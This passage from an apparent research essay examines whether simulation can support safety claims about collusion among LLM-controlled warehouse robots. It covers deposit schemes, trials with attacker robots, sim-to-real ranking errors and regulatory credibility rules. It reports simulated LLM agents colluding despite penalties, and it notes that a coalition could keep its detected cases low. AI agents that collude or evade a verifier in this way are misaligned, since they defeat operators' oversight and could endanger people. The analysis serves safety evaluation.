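*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a system closer to the deposit scheme, because robots put down tokens with each report and can lose them. Twelve robots with cheap cameras have to agree on the colour of a landmark that carries a "valuable" tag. Each report contains a colour reading, a vote and a deposit. The swarm decides once the holders of about two-thirds of the tokens have taken part. The deposit-weighted majority wins and receives the deposits of those who voted against it.

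The experimenters programmed up to four of the twelve robots to attack together by lying about which landmarks were valuable, withholding their reports, combining the two, or blocking other robots' view while shining blue lights.

In 200 hardware trials totaling more than 22 hours, the swarm never agreed on a false value. One or two attackers increased the time to reach agreement by less than 50%, but three or four increased it sharply. The hardest test was four attackers, and with no failures in those 40 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The experimenters stopped to repair robots with lasting faults such as broken motors, so the trials didn't test how the system copes with those.

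In 400 longer simulations, all with four attackers, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens in five trials. If real swarms failed at the same rate, 1.25%, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no failures in 40 trials. The two results are therefore compatible, but they aren't directly comparable because the hardware trials ended at the first agreement, while the simulations continued through many. Pacheco and colleagues left the five failures out of their graphs of how the attackers' token holdings changed because they considered these cases outside the system's intended limits, but an operator estimating risk would have to include them.

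The simulations used errors from real cameras. Whenever a simulated robot saw a landmark, the program picked at random one of the colour readings that the corresponding real robot had recorded. Researchers could test a deposit scheme in the same way, by showing the simulated manager recorded images of honest parking errors. But random picking treats each error as independent, while on a real robot, poor light or another robot in the way can spoil several readings in a row.

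The physical attack is the closest hardware counterpart to the car's blockade. Three or four attackers could form a wall in front of the valuable landmark. The wall delayed agreement about as much as the combined attack did, but the blocking robots lost tokens more slowly. Pacheco and colleagues consider protection against physical attacks an open problem. They suggest the robots could report such attacks and agree on who was responsible, but the swarm would have to judge what it saw, as the manager does in the deposit scheme.

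Swarm Oracle mostly avoids judging motives. Pacheco and colleagues argue that malicious and accidental faults are often impossible to tell apart, so a robot with a dirty camera loses tokens just as a robot that lies does, and can earn them back after it recovers. A manager could likewise penalise every blockade, whatever its cause. Premise 3 would then matter less, but honest robots would lose deposits through accidents. With a deposit of 200, a car that blocked the right arm by mistake in 10% of rounds would lose an average of 20 per round.

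### What a correlation can hide

To test how well simulation predicts performance on robots, researchers score several control programs in both settings and compare the results. They use several measures, which can give very different impressions of the same data, as the invented collusion rates from the earlier example show. With no defence, there were 60 cases of collusion per 100 rounds in simulation and 45 on robots. With deposits, the rates were 2 and 15, and with the marked lane, both were 6.

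| Measure | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line (1 is perfect) | 0.96 |
| Spearman correlation | How well the two rankings agree (1 is perfect) | 0.50 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | How large the real differences are between options that the simulator puts in the wrong order (0 is perfect) | 6 points |
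| Mean bias error | The average of simulated score minus real score (0 is perfect) | +0.7 points |

The Pearson correlation is very high because having no defence is much worse than either alternative in both settings. But deposits beat the marked lane in simulation and lose to it on robots, so relying on the simulation would mean choosing the wrong defence. Roboticists call this reversal a rank inversion. *SimFoundry* (2026) notes that Pearson correlation doesn't directly measure whether a simulator preserves rankings.

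Spearman correlation is sensitive to the inversion but, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes, ignores the size of the real difference between the two options. The rank violation accounts for that size by taking, for each option, the largest real difference from any option that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. These differences are 9 points for the deposits, 9 for the marked lane and 0 for no defence, so the average is 6.

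*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which compares a simulated surgical robot with a real one, adds the mean bias error. This error is close to zero in the example because an overestimate of 15 points nearly cancels an underestimate of 13. An operator who had promised to keep collusion below 5 in 100 could not learn from any of the four measures that the rate with deposits is actually 15 in 100.

### Rankings that changed on hardware

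Swarm researchers have found rank inversions in real data. The best-known examples involve two methods that write control programs automatically by testing many candidates in a simulator. EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel movements. Chocolate is more restricted, because it can only combine and adjust ready-made behaviours, such as stopping or driving towards a light.

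In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared Chocolate with EvoStick and several more advanced evolutionary methods. Each method produced ten programs for each of five tasks, and swarms of 20 robots ran them. In simulation, the evolved programs performed about as well as Chocolate's and sometimes better. On physical robots, they all did significantly worse than Chocolate's and only slightly better than random movement.

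The change arose partly because simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck. The real robots also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, which disrupted coordinated movement. But the randomly moving robots performed about the same in both settings, so a poor simulator alone doesn't explain the change. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the evolved networks had adapted to details of the simulator that don't exist in reality.

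The inversion doesn't occur on every task. In *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023), Chocolate and EvoStick performed similarly in simulation on four tasks. On robots, Chocolate did better on one, gathering quickly in a marked area, and the two remained similar on the other three.

A larger comparison shows that such rankings can be unreliable. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) collected 1,021 control programs for 45 tasks, each with a score from real robots, and compared them in 43,520 pairs. The simulator used to develop the programs correctly predicted the better one in only 47% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. Picking the program it ranked higher gave a real-robot score that was, on average, 26% below the better program's.

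The simulator predicted the level of performance much less accurately for evolved networks than for programs assembled from ready-made behaviours, as Chocolate's are. The typical gap between predicted and real performance was about five times the real performance for evolved networks, and about a third of the real performance for the assembled programs.

Ligot and Birattari call a simulator that played no part in a program's design a "pseudo-reality". One such simulator predicted real performance better than the one used for design, cutting the typical error from 100% to about 50%. It helped much less in choosing between programs, raising the share of correct choices from 47% to 54%. Their earlier paper, *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018), had shown that the ranking of programs can reverse between two simulators. *Simulation-only experiments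 to mimic the effects of the reality gap* adds that performance can drop in the second simulator even when it is no more complex than the first.

Researchers can also tune the deposit in an anti-collusion scheme to a simulator. If they raise it until collusion disappears, they have fitted it to that simulator's tasks, payoffs and prompts. They could test it in a second simulation with different task lengths, wording and verifier errors. If it doesn't prevent collusion there, they have little reason to expect it to work on robots.

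Success in a second simulator would still be weaker evidence than a hardware test. The review *Towards applied swarm robotics* recommends validating simulation results on real robots, or at least in a second simulator, which it calls a pseudo-reality. It also warns that results from today's small research robots may not carry over to the more advanced machines that real applications need. All the swarm results described here come from such robots.

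### Recent simulators for robot arms

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report much closer agreement between simulated and physical results for policies that control robots handling objects. Several use a world model, a neural network trained to predict what a robot's camera will show after each action. The policy chooses an action based on the predicted image, the world model predicts the next image, and this repeats without a physical robot.

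*RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies' scores in a world model with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.989. The Spearman correlation was 0.970, about what would result if the two rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbouring policies. With only eight policies, the Pearson estimate is uncertain, but even the lower end of a rough 95% confidence interval (0.94 to 0.998) indicates strong agreement.

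Several differences could explain why these results are much better than those for swarms. The leaderboard policies were presumably not developed in RoboWorld's simulator, so they could not have learned to exploit its flaws. A leaderboard may also include clearly good and clearly bad policies, which are easier to rank than similar ones. Broad coverage may matter too, because the correlation improved as additional trials covered more environments and tasks.

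How closely simulated success rates match real ones varies more. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model's predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points over 90 matched sessions. The gaps in *SO-101 Bench* were much larger. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in simulation. It tested each policy from 20 starting positions per task, so the success rates are quite uncertain. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 27% to 73%.

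An average error of 2.41 percentage points is small for a policy that succeeds half the time, but large compared with a 5% limit on collusion. If the collusion rate were 3% in simulation, an error of that size could put the real rate at 5.4%, above the limit.

Some checks on hardware are very limited. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot, and one failed in both. Coin tosses would match all three results one time in eight. According to the paper, recreating a simulated scene's objects, textures and camera positions in the real world is very difficult, which is part of the reason for using a simulator.

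Combining tasks can also make a simulator look better than it is. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, which gives a more reliable estimate than a few methods on one task. But suppose two methods score 90% and 80% on an easy task in simulation, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. On robots, they score 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 10% and 20% on the hard one. The simulator ranks the methods in the wrong order on both tasks, yet the Pearson correlation across all four pairs of scores is 0.96 because it correctly predicts which task is easier. *H2RBench* therefore also reports rank violations within each task.

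A simulator that predicts averages well may still predict individual runs poorly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that a real run and a simulated run from the same starting position may not correlate highly. To improve the match, it averages simulated results from 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one. A manager who replays a suspected blockade in a simulator might therefore learn how often an honest car stops in front of the right arm, but not whether this particular stop was an accident.

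These robot-arm studies measure task success, and comparable evidence on collusion would need far more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collusion rates of 2% and 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 590 independent rounds in simulation and the same number on hardware. At 15 minutes per round, the hardware rounds would take about 150 hours, nearly seven times as long as all the Swarm Oracle hardware trials combined.

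## How much weight simulation can bear in a safety claim

Simulation can contribute most to an existence claim, less to a ranking claim and least to a level claim.

An operator can simulate thousands of combinations of prompts, rewards and tasks overnight to find out which might lead warehouse vehicles to collude, then stage the few most worrying ones with real vehicles. Showing that real vehicles can collude still requires one physical case, but simulation saves the operator from staging hundreds of harmless combinations.

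For a ranking claim, simulation can narrow a long list of defences to two or three. The number of physical rounds needed to confirm the ranking depends on how large the real differences are. The earlier invented rates for the physical robots were 45% with no defence, 15% with deposits and 6% with the marked lane. At those rates, an operator needs about 36 rounds with deposits and 36 with no defence to have an 80% chance of detecting that deposits help, at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the marked lane beats deposits takes about 180 rounds of each. Since the simulation ranked these two in the wrong order, the operator would have to test more than the simulation's first choice on physical robots.

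Simulation alone adds little support to a claim about the level of collusion among real robots. Ten thousand simulated rounds without collusion show that the simulated rate is probably below 0.03%. But if the simulated verifier never makes a mistake and the real one rejects half of the true reports, ten thousand more rounds won't reveal the difference.

### Simulated failures and successes

A simulated failure seems to count for more than a simulated success. The claim that a defence prevents collusion applies to every situation the robots will meet, so one realistic failure is enough to disprove it, whereas a success shows only that the defence worked in the situation simulated.

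A failure in simulation may carry over to robots more easily than a success. DeepSeek agents in Liu and colleagues' simulation still colluded 63% of the time with a deposit of 1,000. On robots, late reports and verifier errors would make punishment less likely, so the same deposit would probably fail there too if the stakes were similar. The near-zero collusion rates at larger deposits may not carry over, because the same physical problems could raise them.

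However, a failure may be an artefact of the simulator. The blockade might work only because the right arm can't push the simulated car aside. A model might also collude because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real.

Two probabilities determine how much each simulation result should count. Let *a* be the probability that a defence fails in simulation if it works on robots, and *b* the probability that it fails in simulation if it fails on robots. A simulated failure multiplies the odds that the defence fails on robots by *b*/*a*. A simulated success multiplies the odds that it works on robots by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). The table uses invented values.

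| Simulator | *a* | *b* | Weight of a failure | Weight of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 50% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Harsh | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 5 |
| Barely related to the robots | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 1.2 |

A failure in simulation is therefore more informative than a success only if the simulator is lenient. When the simulator is harsh, with agents instructed to collude and a verifier that often errs, a success is more informative. Many collusion experiments use instructed colluders, which is harsh, and perfect records of what happened, which is lenient, so an operator has to judge these assumptions separately.

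An operator who believes a simulated failure that would not happen on real robots wastes some hardware time or adds an unnecessary precaution, while one who believes a false success may injure somebody. Simulated failures are therefore worth investigating even if the simulator produces many artefacts.

Physical trials can quickly rule out a common failure. If robots colluded in 60% of rounds, as in the simulation, five rounds in a row without collusion would occur only about 1% of the time. If the simulated rate were 2% instead, the operator would need 149 rounds without collusion to rule out a physical rate that high at 95% confidence.

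### What clean physical trials prove

If the true collusion rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no collusion in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without collusion | 95% upper bound | Time at 15 minutes per trial |
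|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 7.5 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 750 hours |

Liu and colleagues do not report how many trials their physical test included, so it supports no useful bound on the failure rate. A single clean trial would rule out only rates above 95%.

An operator needs 299 trials without collusion to support a claim that the collusion rate is below 1%. If the robots collude once, the operator needs 473 trials in total, and if they collude twice, 628.

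A good defence can easily fail this test. If the true collusion rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the robots get through 299 rounds without colluding only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, they do so only 74% of the time. Starting again after each failure weakens the test, because a defence with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

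The bound also assumes that the observer recognises every case of collusion. If the observer notices only 70% of cases, the operator needs 427 rounds without a detected case instead of 299.

Independence is harder to achieve because robots that remember earlier rounds can build up a collusive relationship. As a result, 300 rounds with the same robots provide less evidence than 300 rounds with fresh ones. If collusion tends to develop over a month of working together, each trial has to keep the same robots together for a month. Running 299 of these trials would take 25 years with one group of robots, or two and a half years with ten groups in parallel.

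A new version of the language model also resets the count, unless the operator has good reason to think it makes the same choices as the old version.

### Correcting simulation with paired trials

An inaccurate simulator can still help if the operator measures its errors. To do this, the operator runs the same situations on robots and in simulation, then runs many more in simulation only. The corrected estimate is

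*F* + β(*G*′ − *G*),

where *F* is the robots' average in the paired trials, *G* the simulator's average in the same trials, *G*′ its average in the extra trials and β the weight given to the correction. Statisticians call this the method of control variates.

For example, robots collude in 20 of 100 paired rounds and their simulated counterparts in 12. The rate in 10,000 extra simulated rounds is 15%, so the paired rounds seem to have been less prone to collusion than usual. With a β of 0.5, the operator adds half of the 3-point difference to the physical estimate, raising it from 20% to 21.5%.

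Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight. With *n* paired trials and *k* extra simulated ones, it reduces the variance of the estimate to

1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*)

of its value with the *n* physical trials alone. Here ρ is the correlation between the paired results. With unlimited simulation, the fraction approaches 1 − ρ². The table shows how many times more physical trials an operator would need to get the same precision without simulation.

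| Correlation between paired results | Remaining variance | Gain in effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 0.72 | 48% | 2.1 times |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 times |

Luo, Yang and colleagues tested the method by estimating how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections, using real driving logs and a simulator that reconstructs the logged scenes. With 138 paired scenes and 781 extra simulated ones, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real scenes. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, high enough for a gain of about 100 times with unlimited simulation, so the number of simulated scenes was the main limit.

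The method barely helped with a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07. With 200 paired trials and 400 extra simulated ones, the variance fell by 0.3%. The team then used some of the pairs to learn to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded velocity, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that matching the resulting precision without simulation would have taken 38% more physical tests. But the variance was only about 6% lower than with all 200 physical trials alone, because the team couldn't also use the learning pairs in the estimate.

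*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies a related method to robot arms, with a weight of 1 and intervals that remain valid with few trials. In one experiment, researchers trained an arm to put a toy tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. With 60 paired evaluations and up to 700 extra simulated ones, the correlation was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer hardware trials.

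With the best weight and unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.72 could save about half of the real trials. The actual saving is smaller, probably in part because the method uses intervals that remain valid in small samples. When the experimenters tried control variates between two simulators, adding simulated trials could make the intervals contain the true average less often. For a safety claim, the smaller saving is the better choice because it comes with guaranteed intervals.

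In a second experiment, the saving depended on a single starting position. A more general robot model put objects in a box from four positions, with a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of over 20%. When the experimenters left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The robot succeeded more often from the other three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained.

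These correlations are between individual trials. The high correlations in recent comparisons of robot-arm simulators are mostly between the average scores of different policies, so they can't be used in this formula. A high correlation between individual trials is hard to achieve when the event is rare. If collusion occurs in 1% of rounds both on the robots and in simulation, a correlation of 0.9 requires the simulator to show collusion in about 90% of the rounds where the robots collude. If it does so in only half of those rounds, the correlation is about 0.5.

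### When no robot has colluded

The correction helps least when the robots never collude in the paired trials, which is the result an operator hopes for. Every physical result is then zero, so the simulated results can't correlate with the physical ones. The best weight for the simulated results, calculated from those data, is therefore zero, and the estimate uses only the physical trials. The measured variance is also zero, so a standard confidence interval would have no width and imply complete certainty, however few trials were run.

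Giving the simulation full weight doesn't solve the problem. The physical collusion rate is the share of rounds in which both the robots and their simulated counterparts collude, plus the share in which only the robots do. The first share can't exceed the simulated rate, which an operator can measure very precisely. Only paired trials can measure the second, and *n* clean ones limit it to about 3/*n*. The physical rate is therefore at most

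simulated rate + 3/*n*.

With 60 clean paired trials and a simulated rate near zero, the limit is about 5%, the same as for 60 physical trials without a simulator. Neither paper makes this calculation, but Luo, Yang and colleagues warn that their method estimates averages and may not capture safety-critical extremes.

An operator can still use simulation to decide where to test. Suppose simulated vehicles collude only when they compete for the last free loading bay, and such competition occurs in 10% of rounds. Thirty clean physical trials of that situation would put an upper bound of 10% on the collusion rate there, or 1% across all rounds, with a tenth of the trials usually needed. But this calculation assumes that the robots never collude in the other 90% of rounds, and only the simulation supports that assumption. Thirty clean physical trials in those rounds would still leave a collusion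 rate of up to 10% possible there.

### What regulators require

Regulators of cars and medical devices accept simulation as evidence under certain conditions. Under the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426), a manufacturer may combine simulation with track and public-road tests, but the tests for approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, covering tasks such as lane keeping and collision avoidance.

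The manufacturer must also show that its simulation is credible for the intended use:

- It must define the scope of the simulation, explain its assumptions and limitations, and list the scenarios used to validate it.
- It must compare simulated with real results on chosen measures, meet thresholds set in advance, and justify the size of the gap it tolerates.
- It must identify the parameters that most affect the results.
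- It must estimate the uncertainty from input data, parameters and the structure of the model, work out how this affects the results, and add safety margins where necessary.
- It must store every version that produced data for certification, and be able to rerun models with random elements exactly.

The EU rules set no single figure for acceptable agreement between simulation and reality. How closely the authority examines a simulation depends on how badly an error could hurt people and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking but left these credibility rules unchanged.

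The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a similar regulation on driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting parties six months to object. The draft becomes UN Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

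UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management systems and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe an approach that relies less on fixed pass marks than on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough).

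A separate UN workshop discussed letting manufacturers replace physical tests with virtual ones under other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) matches the evidence it expects to the risk. The FDA's guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers models that apply physical laws or known mechanisms. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, reported that the draft guidance's nine-step framework draws heavily on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

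Under V&V 40, engineers first define the question and the "context of use", the model's exact role in answering it. They then assess the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Higher risk calls for more thorough checks of the code, closer comparison with experiments and a fuller account of uncertainty. Engineers must also judge whether the validation experiments are relevant to the context of use.

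The FDA guidance doesn't apply to standalone machine-learning or AI models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A society of LLM agents is therefore further from the simulations the guidance covers than a model of gripper friction would be.

### A claim about warehouse robots

Suppose an operator claims that a deposit scheme keeps collusion among warehouse robots below 1% of rounds, where a round is one competition for a loading bay. The requirements in the rules for cars and medical devices make a useful checklist for this claim, although the rules don't govern it. The table compares those requirements with the evidence from Liu and colleagues' study.

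| Requirement | What the warehouse claim needs | What the deposit study provides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks, fleet size, models, deposits and length of service covered | Ten simulated agents with many short tasks, and three robots with one task |
| Validation | Collusion rates from matched simulated and physical rounds | Collusion rates from simulation only |
| Sensitivity | Effects of wording, late reports and verifier errors, as well as the deposit | Effects of the deposit, temperature and removing parts of the scheme |
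| Uncertainty | An interval for the collusion rate and a safety margin | Rates without the number of decisions behind them |
| Physical tests | At least 299 independent rounds without collusion | An unreported number of trials |

On this evidence, the operator can't support the 1% claim, although the study's simulation would help it choose which deposits to test first. For a 1% limit, the tolerated difference between the simulated and real-robot rates must be well below one percentage point.

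Under V&V 40's idea of risk, the required evidence depends on the harm collusion could cause as well as its rate. If colluding vehicles would only delay a delivery, the operator might rely on a fairly rough simulation and correct the deposit later. If they could force another vehicle off a ramp, a wrong decision could injure somebody, and the same simulation would need much stronger validation.

Simulation saves little physical testing when a safety claim concerns a rare event. To support a claim that collusion occurs in fewer than 1% of rounds, the operator might require a simulated rate below 0.4%, leaving 0.6 percentage points for collusion that occurs only among the robots. Supporting the 0.4% limit takes about 750 clean simulated rounds, which are easy to run. Supporting the 0.6-point limit takes about 500 clean paired rounds on hardware, compared with 299 for testing the 1% claim directly.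 The paired approach therefore needs more physical trials, and because it combines two 95% bounds, the overall confidence could be as low as 90%.

The extra work could save effort later, because the EU regulation allows manufacturers to carry over results from earlier credibility assessments. A warehouse operator following the same principle might reuse a validated simulation after changing the floor layout. Reuse would be harder to justify after changing the language model, because the model determines whether the robots collude.

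It is also hard to meet the requirement to store the simulation and rerun it exactly when using a cloud model. The provider may change or withdraw the model, and repeated calls may give different answers to the same prompt. An open-weight model, which the operator can download and keep, would make compliance easier.

Under the EU rules, a vehicle manufacturer must still report critical incidents without delay after approval, and show every year that the system's performance is consistent with the safety assessment made before it went on sale. A warehouse operator could likewise keep counting cases of collusion. If the true rate was 2% instead of the promised 1%, the operator should expect about 20 cases in 1,000 rounds instead of 10. But the count includes only the cases that the verifier recognises, so a clever coalition could keep it low.

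The tests in the EU regulation don't deal with collusion. They include other vehicles blocking a toll gate or a motorway exit, but they only check whether the automated vehicle copes with the obstruction, so two vehicles could each pass every test and still collude. The UN approach is more open-ended, because manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk, and a safety case could include collusion that endangers people. A deal that only gives two robots an unfair share of the loading bays would probably fall outside such a rule, because it would not be a safety risk.
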